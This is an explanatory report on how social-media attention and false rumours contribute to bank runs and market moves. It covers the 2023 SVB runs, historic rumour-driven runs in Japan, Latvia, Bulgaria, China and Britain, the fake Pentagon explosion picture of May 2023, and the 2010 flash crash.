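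The tone of tweets may still be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't contribute to a run, because people can become more negative about a bank that is already in trouble. *Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026) examines 160,000 tweets about SVB, Signature Bank and a control group of banks that had no run. Sentiment turned significantly more negative before both runs, and for SVB the change was sharp enough to see by eye. Its value as an early warning depends on how often the same change occurs at banks that don't go on to have a run.

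### Twitter attention in quiet years

Attention might have mattered in March 2023 only because there was a crisis. *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) looked for the same pattern between 2009 and 2022, using about 4 million tweets and 861 listed American banks. It focused on "non-core" deposits, which customers move more readily. These include large uninsured time deposits and make up about 13% of deposits at the average bank.

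Some of this money left when a bank's profits fell. The response was 41% stronger at banks in the middle third for Twitter attention, and 74% stronger at those in the top third, than at those in the bottom third. Core deposits hardly reacted. Attention made no difference when profits were better than usual, so tweets alone did not drive money out of healthy banks.

Negative tone strengthened the response in these data, which is in some tension with the August 2025 result. But the effect of attention was 3.3 times as large, so attention mattered more than tone in both studies.

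Twitter might simply alert depositors to bad results they would otherwise have missed. Gam and his co-authors reasoned that, if so, attention should matter little at banks whose condition is already easy to judge from public information. They found that it mattered there too, and concluded that depositors were responding to knowing that others were watching. That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because even excellent public information about a bank can go unread until somebody tweets it.

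In November 2017 Twitter raised the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters, which allowed a better test of cause and effect. Posts about banks that had previously attracted little discussion then rose by nearly 38% relative to posts about other banks. At one of these less-discussed banks, a ten-percentage-point fall in return on equity (profit as a percentage of the owners' money) went with a loss of non-core deposits equal to about 1.2% of the bank's assets before the change and about 2.7% after it.

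Twitter lengthened tweets for reasons unrelated to obscure banks, so this is good evidence that attention can cause outflows. But the jump seems suspiciously large for a 38% increase in posts about banks that hardly anyone was discussing. American interest rates were also rising in 2018, which may have given these banks' depositors other reasons to move their money. Even the larger figure, measured over two quarters, is far from a run.

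### Who moved their money, and when

Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, economists at Federal Reserve banks, could observe withdrawals more directly. A depositor who leaves one bank usually has to send the money to another, and large transfers mostly go through Fedwire, a Federal Reserve payment system. The economists used confidential Fedwire records to compare each bank's daily net outflow with its own history over the previous year.

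They counted an outflow as a run if it was more than five standard deviations above the bank's average. If a bank's daily net payments have a standard deviation of $20 million, it would have to lose over $100 million more than usual in one day. Because the threshold is based on each bank's own history, an ordinary busy day at a bank with erratic payments doesn't count as a run. The method works only for banks that make enough transfers to have a meaningful average, which limited the sample to 663 banks.

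Twenty-two of the banks had a run between 9 and 14 March. Share prices were a rough guide to which ones. Of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20%, only nine had a run. Another nine listed banks had runs with smaller falls in their shares, and the remaining four had no listed shares, so a study of share prices would miss them. Prices and outflows moved together on the worst days, but price falls accounted for less than half of the variation in outflows. On 14 March, shares recovered but outflows continued.

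The 4.3 points are therefore best read as a measure of how frightened investors were. Some investors were presumably guessing what depositors would do, and they often guessed wrong. None of this overturns the Twitter study, which also found a link with quarterly deposits.

A relatively small number of large depositors did nearly all the damage, and a good deal of their money went to the country's biggest banks. On the days of the runs, the value of payments leaving the affected banks more than tripled, while the number of payments rose by only about 20%. The economists found almost no sign of a run in the Automated Clearing House, which carries payrolls and most household transfers between banks. They acknowledge that smaller depositors might have followed if the government had not stepped in.

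The timing of the runs points to a trigger other than Twitter. Five banks had runs on Friday 10 March, and they sent about 90% of that day's outgoing money after noon, compared with about two thirds for banks on an ordinary day. News that regulators had closed SVB came out just before noon. On Sunday evening the government guaranteed all deposits at the two failed banks, SVB and Signature, but nineteen banks still had runs on Monday, some for the second time. Monday's withdrawals were spread through the day, so they do not look like a backlog of orders placed before the guarantee.

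Banks with less capital, less cash and more uninsured deposits were more likely to have a run. But of the 602 banks that had no run, 148 were in the worst tenth on one of four measures of weakness, and another 37 were in the worst tenth on two or more. Runs occurred at 7.6% of listed banks and 1.0% of unlisted ones, and most of that gap remained after the economists adjusted for differences in the banks' finances.

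This is close to what Morris and Shin's theory predicts, since a listed bank gives everyone the same public signals to react to. Cipriani and his co-authors call the part they cannot explain a "sunspot residual". That name may overstate the role of panic, because the residual also contains whatever they could not observe, such as which company treasurers talk to one another. The evidence is stronger for public signals in general than for Twitter in particular, because their data cannot separate Twitter's effect from that of the other things that come with a stock-market listing: a visible share price, more press coverage and detailed public accounts.

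Most of the 22 banks survived. Only two failed during those days, whereas 38% of the runs between 1863 and 1934 ended in failure, according to Liberty Street Economics' *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (2026), which draws on the newspaper records described earlier. The historical failure rate was 63% for the weakest tenth of banks and almost zero for the strongest. The survivors of 2023 could borrow heavily from public and government-backed lenders, so their survival is weaker evidence that runs are harmless than it might seem.

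By the end of June 2023, the surviving banks had on average made up their lost deposits, though they had to pay higher interest to do it. The June 2026 revision by Cipriani and colleagues adds that the banks eventually replaced uninsured deposits with insured ones, so a recovery in a bank's total deposits does not mean that the people who ran had changed their minds. The surviving banks' shares did not catch up with those of other banks until August.

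### Why the runs were so fast

In each of the three fastest bank runs of 2023, depositors withdrew around 20–30% of deposits in a day, according to the Financial Stability Board. That was more than on the worst day of any earlier run its members reported. In the St. Louis Fed essay described earlier, the historian Jonathan Rose attributed only part of this speed to smartphones and social media.

The payments data support him. The depositors who mattered were mostly large institutions sending wire transfers, as at Continental Illinois in 1984. Households barely took part in the run, so mobile banking cannot have made much difference.

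The make-up of the depositors is therefore the more convincing explanation. The Financial Stability Board found that the banks relied unusually heavily on uninsured deposits, and that the concentration of those deposits probably contributed to the large outflows. Twitter may have helped these depositors find out sooner that others were leaving. On the Thursday of the SVB run, the subject spread from investors to everyone else in only two and a half hours, but there is no comparable record for 1984.

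### True posts, human authors and one old video

None of these studies tests the effect of an invented rumour. SVB had lost money, most of its deposits were uninsured, and customers who tweeted that they were withdrawing their money often were. As far as anyone has shown, people wrote the influential posts without AI. The estimates therefore measure how much attention adds to a run when a bank already has real problems. Someone faking a crisis would have to invent the bad news, find an audience for it, and keep that audience convinced and paying attention until depositors moved their money.

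The Twitter data contain one piece of evidence about misleading material. Cookson and colleagues had 31,642 tweets from 2023 that predated the run, and only 12 of them got 30 or more retweets during it. Ten belonged to the January thread about SVB, and one was about real problems at Signature. The twelfth had a video from a Bank of America branch, in which a customer says money is missing from his account and films others with the same complaint.

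The video was genuine and involved no AI. A technical fault had taken money from customers' accounts on 18 January, and the bank had fixed it by the next day. But users retweeted the post 66 times after 8 March, when it looked like news of another bank in trouble. The date appeared below the video, where it was easy to overlook.

Bank of America was in no particular danger that week, and 66 retweets are too few to show how a large bank would cope with a widely shared fake. First Republic, the subject of 1,249 tweets about withdrawals and runs in those few days, would have been a more serious target. The June 2023 draft notes that an unconfirmed report of trouble there could have started a run and so become true, making it hard for researchers to say afterwards whether it had been misinformation.

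## Case histories: runs started by false rumours about banks

In December 1973 a Japanese schoolgirl told two friends that she had a job lined up at Toyokawa Shinkin Bank, a small local lender. They teased her that banks were dangerous, meaning that a bank might be robbed. She took the joke seriously and asked a relative that evening whether the bank was safe. Over the next few days the question passed through more relatives and a hairdresser to a couple who ran a dry-cleaning shop, and by then it had become a claim that the bank would fail. Police later traced the chain, and *A Study of the Consistency Between Theoretical and Experimental Analysis* (Arima, Saito and colleagues, 2019) recounts it.

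Five days after the joke, a customer who had not heard the rumour borrowed the dry cleaners' telephone and asked his wife to withdraw 1.2 million yen for a business payment. The cleaner's wife overheard him and took the call as proof of the rumour. The couple withdrew 1.8 million yen of their own and rang about 20 acquaintances, one of whom spread the warning by amateur radio. Depositors eventually withdrew about 2 billion yen from a healthy bank, according to Nagaoka and Takemura (2008), in *Case Studies of Bank Run in Financial Institutions*.

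Nobody in this chain seems to have lied, and the most persuasive evidence was a real withdrawal that had nothing to do with the rumour. Arima and his colleagues saw something similar in laboratory experiments with students at Kansai University. The students played depositors, and at first they clicked a mouse only if they wanted to withdraw. The imaginary banks failed more often than theory predicted. The researchers suspected that students could hear each other clicking, so they added a second button for leaving the money in. Once everyone had to click, the results came close to the prediction. Their explanation came after the fact, but it fits the overheard telephone call well.

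### Five runs compared

In the other four cases, the rumours were more elaborate and spread through newer channels. In December 2011, Latvians read on Twitter and in text messages that Swedbank, the country's largest bank, had stopped operating in Estonia and that its cash machines in Sweden were not working. Customers emptied 126 of its 298 Latvian machines, according to The Local's *Swedbank hit by 'Twitter-generated' Latvia panic* (2011). In June 2014, unknown senders texted and emailed journalists and other opinion leaders in Bulgaria, saying that two banks were unstable and that people should withdraw their money, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian bank under assault in smear campaign issues assurances* (2014). First Investment Bank, the country's third largest, then lost over 10% of its deposits in a day.

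A much more specific rumour spread in China in March 2014, that a rural bank in Sheyang county had turned away a customer who wanted to withdraw 200,000 yuan. MarketPulse reported that local officials and bankers denied it and that Reuters could not verify it. In London in May 2019, WhatsApp users passed on a warning that Metro Bank was in financial difficulty and that customers should empty their accounts and safe-deposit boxes. According to Euromoney's *WhatsApp pours fuel on Metro Bank’s PR fire*, others added that the bank would not open on Monday and that customers would lose anything left in the boxes.

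| Bank | Claim | Channel | Withdrawn | First denial | What calmed depositors | Survived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyokawa Shinkin, 1973 | About to fail | Conversation, telephone, amateur radio | About 2bn yen | The day after the first rush | Central bank cash and statements, press reports | Yes |
| Swedbank, Latvia, 2011 | Closed in Estonia, no cash in Sweden | Twitter, text messages | About 30m lats (1.5% of deposits) | Within hours of the Sunday rush, two days after the rumours grew | Refilled cash machines, normal service | Yes |
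| First Investment Bank, 2014 | Short of cash | Text messages, email, Facebook | 1.42bn leva in two weeks (19% of deposits) | Same day as the main rush | A weekend's closure, a state deposit of 1.2bn leva | Yes, with state support |
| Sheyang Rural Commercial, 2014 | Refused a withdrawal | Word of mouth, Weibo | Not reported | Within hours | Cash on display, all-night opening, a promise of state backing | Yes |
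| Metro Bank, 2019 | In difficulty, would keep customers' valuables | WhatsApp | Not reported | Same weekend | Denials by the bank | Yes |

None of the five banks failed, and only First Investment Bank is known to have lost a large share of its deposits. The amounts withdrawn are rough estimates. For Swedbank, they range from 10 million lats on the Sunday alone to 36 million for the whole episode, the figure given in Oborune's *Merry Crisis and a Happy New Fear* (2011). Sources also disagree about the size of the queues at Metro Bank. The Independent's *Metro Bank says customers’ money safe after WhatsApp rumour sparks panic* reported hundreds of people, while Bank Innovation's *A WhatsApp rumor challenges a challenger bank* (2019) reported "tens, not thousands".

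Most Swedbank depositors who could have continued the run evidently didn't want to. The bank was refilling its cash machines, and its branches opened on Monday, when a reporter found a queue of only 20 people at one in Riga. This is evidence against a suggestion in a London School of Economics (LSE) blog post that the bank's losses stayed small because the panic came at a weekend and withdrawals had to stop when the machines were empty. That explanation would be worrying now that customers can transfer money at any hour.

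### What a failure nearby contributes

Depositors in four of the five places had seen a financial firm fail. The oldest failure was in the town next to Toyokawa, seven years before the run there, but the dry cleaner had been one of its victims. In Latvia, the authorities had taken over a smaller bank, Krajbanka, three weeks before the run on Swedbank, and Krajbanka's customers could not get at their money for days, according to *Wave of panic cash withdrawals sweeps Latvia after false rumours* (Paterson, 2011). *Rumors hit Swedbank* (The Baltic Times, 2011) reported that many people queuing at Swedbank's cash machines said the same thing had happened before Krajbanka collapsed.

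Qu Guohua, a resident of Sheyang, had good reason to take such rumours seriously. In January 2013 a friend warned him that the loan company holding his 30,000 yuan was about to go out of business. He got his money out, but some of the people behind him in the queue did not, according to NDTV's *How rumour sparked panic and three day bank run in Chinese city* (2014). China also had no deposit insurance at the time, according to CNN Money's *China bank hit by multi-day cash run* (2014).

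In a sixth case, in Japan in 2003, a woman sent an email claiming that Saga Bank would fail on 26 December, and recipients forwarded it as a chain letter. On the evening of 25 December about 200 people queued at the cash machines at the bank's head office, and customers withdrew 18 billion yen more that day than on the same date a year earlier, Nagaoka and Takemura report. The bank was sound, but a local credit co-operative had failed a few months before.

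The Lithuanian bank Snoras had failed in November 2011, but Swedbank and the Lithuanian authorities said that withdrawals in Lithuania had not risen. The rumours were about Latvia's neighbours and Sweden, and they circulated mainly in Latvia. This suggests that the Latvian run needed both the earlier failure and the rumour, although a single comparison between two countries is limited evidence.

How closely the bank in the rumour resembles the one that failed also seems to matter. Bulgarians heard that First Investment Bank was in trouble two days, or at most a few more, after the central bank took control of Corporate Commercial Bank (KTB), which had run out of cash. These were the country's only two large Bulgarian-owned banks, and the European Commission's *Restructuring plan of First Investment Bank (FIB)* (2014) says that this made First Investment Bank particularly vulnerable. Swedbank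 had a large foreign parent and little in common with Krajbanka. It lost 1.5% of its deposits, while First Investment Bank lost 19%. The theory described earlier would predict this, though the two episodes differed in many other ways.

Metro Bank was already in trouble when the rumour spread, though its customers had no memory of a nearby bank failing. Its shares had fallen 70% since January after it disclosed an accounting error, according to Which?'s *Metro Bank share price plummets* (2019), and it was trying to raise £350 million from investors. Worry about its finances therefore had some basis, although the claim that it would keep people's valuables was false. Deposit insurance was little reassurance about the valuables, because jewellery in a safe-deposit box isn't a deposit. City A.M.'s *Metro Bank shares sink to fresh all-time lows after Whatsapp rumours* reported that the shares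 fell another 11% on the Monday after the queues.

### Denials and cash

Every bank denied the rumour within about a day of the first rush, but in most cases people kept withdrawing. Toyokawa's first attempt, a notice inviting anyone with doubts about its finances to come upstairs, made things worse because depositors concluded that staff were holding a bankruptcy meeting there. Even after the police had explained where the rumour came from, some residents insisted that three schoolgirls could not have caused the run and that the official account was political.

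On the morning of 27 June, First Investment Bank promised to honour every withdrawal, even if that meant staying open late. It undermined its own denial in the early afternoon, when it stopped paying and cited "technical problems", according to Business Recorder's *Attacks prompt Bulgarian central bank warning* (2014). The central bank and the prime minister also vouched for the banking system that day, while customers withdrew 788 million leva.

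The bank's liquid funds at the end of 2013 were equal to 26.4% of deposits, or roughly 2 billion leva, enough to cover about two and a half days of withdrawals at that rate. The Commission concluded that the bank would not have survived with a less liquid balance sheet. The state deposited 1.2 billion leva on the Sunday, and on Monday only dozens of people were withdrawing their savings, according to Reuters' *Bulgarian depositors withdraw savings as crisis simmers*.

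In Toyokawa and Sheyang the banks showed depositors the money. The Toyokawa bank stacked banknotes from the Bank of Japan a metre high and five metres wide, where customers could see them from the counter. In Sheyang armoured cars kept delivering cash, branches stayed open all night, and by the third day some customers were paying money back in. Frightened depositors worry that the bank will run out of cash, and seeing it addresses that fear. It is hard to say how much this achieved by itself, because officials were vouching for both banks at the same time. Customers who bank on their phones also would not see cash displayed in a branch.

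The run cost Swedbank little. The bank made a profit in Latvia that year and gained more than 45,000 customers who used it as their main bank (Kolyako, 2012, *Swedbank earned LVL 80.4 mln in profit in Latvia*). First Investment Bank could not safely repay the state after five months as planned, so the government extended 900 million leva of the support until May 2016. The bank did not expect its deposits to return to their earlier level before 2016.

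### Why five survivors prove less than they seem to

Five banks is a very small sample. If false rumours caused one in five of the banks they hit to fail, a random sample of five would still contain no failures about a third of the time.

The recorded cases are also not a random sample. People conclude that a rumour was false when the bank survives, but tend to conclude that it was true when the bank fails, even if the run caused the failure. A sound bank that failed because of a false rumour could therefore be recorded as a weak bank whose depositors were well informed. The New York Times reported in December 1930 that a small merchant's false rumour had started the run on the Bank of United States, according to Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan (2014). The bank failed, and Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz later argued that the run had no basis in its finances. Chakravarty and his co-authors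 point out that historical data do not reveal what depositors believed, so it is very difficult to tell whether they were acting on false information.

Leaving out rumours that caused no run creates a bias in the other direction. If a hundred people receive a message about a bank and ignore it, no newspaper covers the story. Readers can use the five cases to see how a run develops, but not to estimate how often a false rumour starts one.

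Governments and central banks also have an interest in blaming rumours. Bulgaria's central bank governor called a leak about KTB a deliberate "attack" on the bank, according to Gulf Times' *Accusations fly in Bulgaria's dramatic bank run*. In November 2014 the central bank revoked KTB's licence because KTB was insolvent. A week after the run on KTB began, officials had used much the same language about First Investment Bank, and depositors could not easily tell that the reassurance was better founded this time.

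The evidence that First Investment Bank was sound is reasonable but not independent of the rescue. Bulgaria's support scheme was open only to solvent banks, so the authorities had to treat the bank as solvent to help it. The bank's restructuring plan also called for better risk management and corporate governance. Latvia's prime minister said people had spread the Swedbank rumours to destabilise the country, but gave no details. In Toyokawa, the best-documented case, the police found no plot.

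### No documented run started with AI

Searches of English-language news and web pages found no documented case from 2024 to 2026 in which AI-made material about a bank led to withdrawals. They did not cover Chinese or Persian sources, so they could easily have missed a local case. Officials were still discussing AI and bank runs as a future danger in November 2026, when Barr warned about AI agents, according to EconoTimes.

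Convincing fake pictures of bank queues have been possible since at least 2023, when Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used the image generator DALL-E 2 to make pictures of crowds queuing outside invented banks. He made them as a demonstration for Newsweek's *Fake bank runs spark fears real panic*. A picture of a queue could be more dangerous than a false claim about a bank's accounts, because it shows other people withdrawing their money. Real photographs of queues helped to spread the panic at Metro Bank, and in Saga people joined the queue because they saw it.

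A small run caused by AI could still go unnoticed. Reporters learned of the five earlier runs because customers stood in the street or emptied cash machines, but they can't see people moving money by phone. A bank that has lost 1% of its deposits also has little reason to announce the loss. Messages in private WhatsApp groups are hard for outsiders to see, as Business Insider noted in the Metro Bank case. If the rumour were only a few typed sentences, investigators might never find out whether a person or an AI model had written them.

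## Price records: what false news has done to financial markets

Exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second, whereas no record shows how many depositors a rumour frightened. If a false report moves share prices, the move should appear in the trading records. But prices move all day, usually for no reason anyone can identify, so it is hard to tell whether a report caused a particular move.

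### How big is a big move?

Economists handle this with an event study, which compares a price's movement after an event with how it would normally have moved over the same period. For a single company, they base the comparison on the rest of the market. Suppose a bank's shares fall 3% after a rumour while the market falls 1%, and the bank's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. The market accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the fall, and the other 1.8 points are the "abnormal return", the part the rumour might explain.

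A reported explosion at the Pentagon could affect every share at once, leaving no unaffected group of shares to serve as a baseline. A move in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, therefore has to be compared with the index's own usual movement. A fairly typical annual volatility for the index is 16%. If successive price changes are independent, the typical change grows with the square root of time. A trading year has about 252 days, each with 78 five-minute intervals, or 19,656 in total. The square root of that is about 140, so a typical five-minute move is 16% divided by 140, or about 0.11%.

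Most news outlets reported that the Pentagon picture lowered the S&P 500 by about 0.3%, which is 2.6 times the typical five-minute move. Under a normal distribution, the index falls that far in roughly one five-minute interval out of 230, which is once every three trading days, or twice if rises count too. The true frequency is probably higher, because real markets produce more extreme moves than a normal distribution predicts and are more volatile than average in the hour after opening.

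The answer is sensitive to the volatility figure. Options Analysis Suite's *SPX Options History* (2023) reports that option prices implied an average volatility of 14.4% for May 2023, while actual volatility was 13.4%. At 13.4%, a fall of 0.3% in five minutes happens about once every three weeks.

Either way, the size of the fall proves little. The exact timing matters a great deal, though. The chance of such a fall in one particular five-minute interval is below half of one percent, so a fall straight after the rumour would be hard to put down to luck. This reasoning works only if the rumour determines which interval is examined, because anyone who starts from a dip in prices and then searches Twitter for an explanation will nearly always find one.

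### 22 May 2023 by the minute

The picture was on Twitter more than an hour before prices moved. *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion go viral* (Saliba, 2023) reports that ABC News found a tweet with it from 8:42 a.m., 48 minutes before the stock market opened. The picture had apparently come from Facebook, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). After the market opened, shares traded for about half an hour with no reported effect from the picture.

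The times of the later posts below come mainly from The Washington Post's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral* (2023) and an earlier version that The Day printed. The prices are from a CNN report by O'Sullivan and Passantino, *‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion*. Black Dot Research's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI) and Disinformation* gives the time when Nick Waters, of the investigative group Bellingcat, exposed the picture.

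| Time (a.m.) | Posts and checks | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | OSINTdefender (336,000 followers) posts the claim with the picture | |
| 10:06 | "Walter Bloomberg" (over 650,000 followers) and another market-news account post the claim as text only | S&P 500 up 0.02% on Friday's close |
| 10:09 | | S&P 500 down 0.15% |
| 10:10 | A captain at Arlington's fire department gets the first call about it | Dow Jones index about 80 points below its 10:06 level |
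| 10:11 | "Bloomberg Feed" (under 1,000 followers) posts the claim with the picture | S&P 500 above Friday's close again |
| 10:13 | | Dow fully recovered |
| 10:17 | "Walter Bloomberg" says the original account has deleted its tweet | |
| 10:19 | Waters calls the picture fake | |
| 10:24 | "Walter Bloomberg" relays a denial from a Pentagon spokesperson | |
| 10:27 | The fire department denies the explosion | |

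Neither "Bloomberg" account was connected to the news agency. "Bloomberg Feed" cannot have caused the fall, because it posted the picture after the fall was over. It got the blame because it had a blue check mark and looked official.

The post that coincided with the start of the fall had no picture, so AI's part in the episode is less clear than the headlines suggested. OSINTdefender had posted the picture two minutes earlier, and some traders may have seen it, but a trading program that scans headlines can act on the words alone. OSINTdefender's owner told the Post that the report first came from "Walter Bloomberg", on the chat platform Discord, and that the picture came from the Facebook page of someone claiming to work in Arlington. Where "Walter Bloomberg" got the story is unknown. The picture may well have started the rumour, but it's possible that by 10:06 text alone would have moved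 the market just as much.

AI's role in making the picture is also inferred, though on good evidence. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at Berkeley, pointed to mistakes in the building and fence that would not appear if someone had added smoke to a real photograph. Nobody has identified the maker. The building didn't look like the Pentagon, and Renée DiResta, who studied misinformation at Stanford, said that anyone with Photoshop experience could have produced the picture, and probably a better one.

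The table also shows that the S&P 500 was back above Friday's close six minutes before anyone listed there cast doubt on the story, and sixteen minutes before the fire department's denial. This contradicts a common account of how the dip ended. The Los Angeles Times article has the index rebounding as news of the hoax emerged, and Black Dot Research gives fact-checkers much of the credit for limiting the damage. Harrison Dupré wrote in *Seemingly AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Stock Market to Dip* that shares fell even after the authorities had spoken, which the Post's times rule out.

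Traders evidently judged the report for themselves. They could see that no major news agency had confirmed the explosion and, as Waters pointed out, that there were no other pictures or eyewitnesses. Traders who doubted the report could profit by buying, an advantage that depositors who doubt a rumour about their bank don't have.

Captain Nate Hiner stepped out of a meeting, found no alert from the dispatch software and no emergency calls near the Pentagon, and knew within about five minutes that the story was false. He contacted spokesmen at the Defense Department and the Pentagon's protection agency before posting a denial. The agency's retweet of the denial had 78,000 views by 4 p.m., while the false report from "Walter Bloomberg" had passed 730,000 by early afternoon. None of this affected share prices, which had recovered long before.

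The false claim kept spreading well after the market had stopped reacting to it. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, repeated it to more than three million followers, and the Indian channel Republic TV broadcast the picture, relying on RT's report. Both later withdrew it.

### How far prices fell

Published figures for the fall include 0.15%, 0.26%, 0.29% and 0.3%, and they differ mostly because they are measured from different starting points. The S&P 500 closed on Friday at 4,191.98, according to the broker CAPIS. The New Arab's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023) reports a fall of 0.29% from that close, which implies a low of about 4,180. XTB's *Big fake news about a large explosion at Pentagon moved markets* (2023), a broker's note from the same day, gives the same level. Measured from 10:06, when the index was slightly above Friday's close, the fall to 4,180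 is 0.31%.

CNN's lowest reading, 0.15% below Friday's close at 10:09, implies a fall of only 0.17%. The two figures are consistent if the index reached its low between CNN's readings, most likely around 10:10, when the Dow was at its lowest. The Dow fell 80 to 85 points, or about 0.25%, which is also close to the 0.26% that Harrison Dupré took from Insider. The S&P 500 therefore fell by between 0.17% and 0.31%, and 0.25% is a sensible single estimate. The fall took three or four minutes, and the recovery took no more than about three.

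A much larger figure, $500 billion, spread along with these. WSB-TV (2023) quotes a tweet by the Kobeissi Letter, an investment newsletter, saying that the index fell 30 points, a "$500 billion market cap swing". DW later gave $500 billion as the value of a 0.3% fall. That cannot be right, because the companies in the index would then have been worth $167 trillion. They were worth $34.3 trillion at the end of March 2023, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q1 2023 Buybacks Again Tick up, As Sector Expenditures Shift* (2023). At that value, a 0.25% fall would be a loss of about $86 billion, and a $500 billion loss would need a fall of nearly 1.5%.

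The tweet's $500 billion figure probably came from adding the fall and the recovery together, which counts the same money twice. A 30-point move was 0.7% of the index, or about $250 billion each way. The 30-point fall is also doubtful, because a fall of that size to 4,180 would have to start at 4,210, some 17 points above the index at 10:06. It must include an earlier slide or refer to a broker's own quoted price. Snopes (2023) was right to reject claims of a massive hit to the market.

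The rumour very probably caused the fall. At 16% volatility, the chance of a fall of a quarter of one percent in a particular four minutes chosen in advance is under 1%. US government bonds and gold tend to rise when investors are frightened, and *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023) reports that both briefly rose. The main rival explanation is the dispute over the US debt ceiling, which Fortune noted had investors on edge that week. For that to explain the fall, news about the debt would have to have arrived at 10:06 and lost its effect by 10:11, and accounts of the morning mention no such news.

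The harm was tiny. The index closed at 4,192.63, less than a point above Friday's level. Someone who sold $10,000 of shares at the lowest point got about $31 less than they would have a few minutes earlier.

### Two false headlines that did more

The hacked Associated Press tweet of 23 April 2013 said that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500 fell 0.9% within moments, according to a Financial Times report cited in *FaNDS* (2020), a paper on detecting fake news, and it recovered within minutes. At 16% annual volatility, that fall is about eight times a typical five-minute move. It would be practically impossible under a normal distribution, so we hardly need the timing to rule out chance. The $130 billion loss looks comparable to the Pentagon figures only because the market was much smaller in 2013. The same percentage fall ten years later would have cost about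 $310 billion.

The false headline of 7 April 2025 pushed prices up. President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs the week before, and US shares had lost about a tenth of their value in two days. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025) reconstructs that morning's events. At about 8:30 a.m. a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide what he would decide. At around 10:11 the X account Hammer Capital, which had just over 1,100 followers, posted that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

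Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange were cheering a minute later. About a minute after that, "Walter Bloomberg" posted the headline, the business channel CNBC showed it in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. The White House then denied the report, and both outlets retracted it. Share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18.

The swing's starting time is three minutes before the first known post. Hammer Capital's owner claimed to have been passing on talk from "trading desks", so the rumour may have reached some traders earlier, or the ten minutes may include some ordinary movement. The dollar figure is ambiguous in the same way as the $500 billion. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth a little over $40 trillion that morning, so $2.4 trillion is nearly 6% if it counts only the rise, and about 3% if it counts both the rise and the fall.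 Even 3% is far outside the normal range, because a typical ten-minute move is about 0.6% with yearly volatility at 60%, almost four times the earlier assumption.

| | April 2013 | May 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | White House attacked, president hurt | Explosion near the Pentagon | 90-day pause in tariffs |
| Best-known carrier | Associated Press account | "Walter Bloomberg" | CNBC and Reuters |
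| Move in the S&P 500 | Down 0.9% | Down about 0.25% | Up roughly 3–6% |
| Multiple of a typical move | About 8 | About 2.5 | About 5–9 |
| AI involved | No | Probably, in the picture | No |

AI was apparently involved only in the weakest of the three. To explain why the others were stronger, a price move can be treated as the effect the news would have if true, multiplied by the probability that traders assign to it. If a real attack would lower prices by 5% and traders think there is a 20% chance that it happened, they should sell until prices are down 1%.

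Part of this can be checked for the tariff headline, because two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day. Compared with that rise, the reaction to the false headline was about what we would expect if traders had given it a 30% to 60% chance of being true. This estimate is rough, since the real announcement came with higher tariffs on China and prices had moved in between. Still, it shows that the claim was important enough to cause a huge swing even if traders only half believed it.

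No such benchmark exists for the Pentagon picture. If a confirmed explosion would have lowered prices by 5%, to take an illustrative figure, then a fall of 0.25% means that traders gave the story a one-in-twenty chance of being true. Patrick O'Hare of the analysis firm Briefing.com told AFP at the time that trading machines had probably picked up the story, but that the decline was small for such bad news.

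Traders are more likely to believe a claim from a trusted source. In 2013 the false report came from the Associated Press's real account, and readers had no way to tell that someone else had written it. In 2025 the first source was obscure, but CNBC's banner and the Reuters headline looked like two confirmations. Reuters was relying on CNBC, and neither had checked the claim. The "Walter Bloomberg" account posted both the Pentagon story and the tariff story. Its following had grown only from about 650,000 to 850,000 between the two, so its reach explains little of the difference in their effects.

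Plausibility works in the same way. Two bombs had exploded at the Boston Marathon eight days before the 2013 tweet. Just before the April 2025 headline, an official had been asked the question it appeared to answer and had not given a clear answer. No comparable event had made an explosion at the Pentagon more plausible.

A nervous market can raise the stakes of a claim and increase how far a given amount of buying or selling moves prices. In April 2025 investors badly wanted to know whether tariffs would be paused, and a few words appeared to tell them. The market was also worried in May 2023, but about the debt ceiling, which a fire at the Pentagon would not have affected. The separate effects can't be measured from only three episodes that differ in all these respects. The importance of the claim probably mattered most, followed by its source. The record does show that false news could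 move prices without realistic pictures.

### How a small shock can grow

The term "flash crash" dates from the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell and rebounded sharply. No false report triggered the crash. The US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

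Prices were already falling because of worries about Greece's debt, and many buyers had pulled back. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, which let traders bet on the whole index at once. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the firm had set the program to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.

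High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the contracts at first. Then they began selling them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. This raised the volume of trading, and because the program's speed depended on volume, it sold faster. Meanwhile, standing orders to buy the contracts shrank from almost $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

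The contracts lost more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, and when it resumed, buyers came back and the price began to climb. The fall had already spread to individual shares. Many dealers had switched off their trading programs because they no longer trusted the prices, and a few shares briefly traded for a penny. Most prices were back to reasonable levels by 3 p.m.

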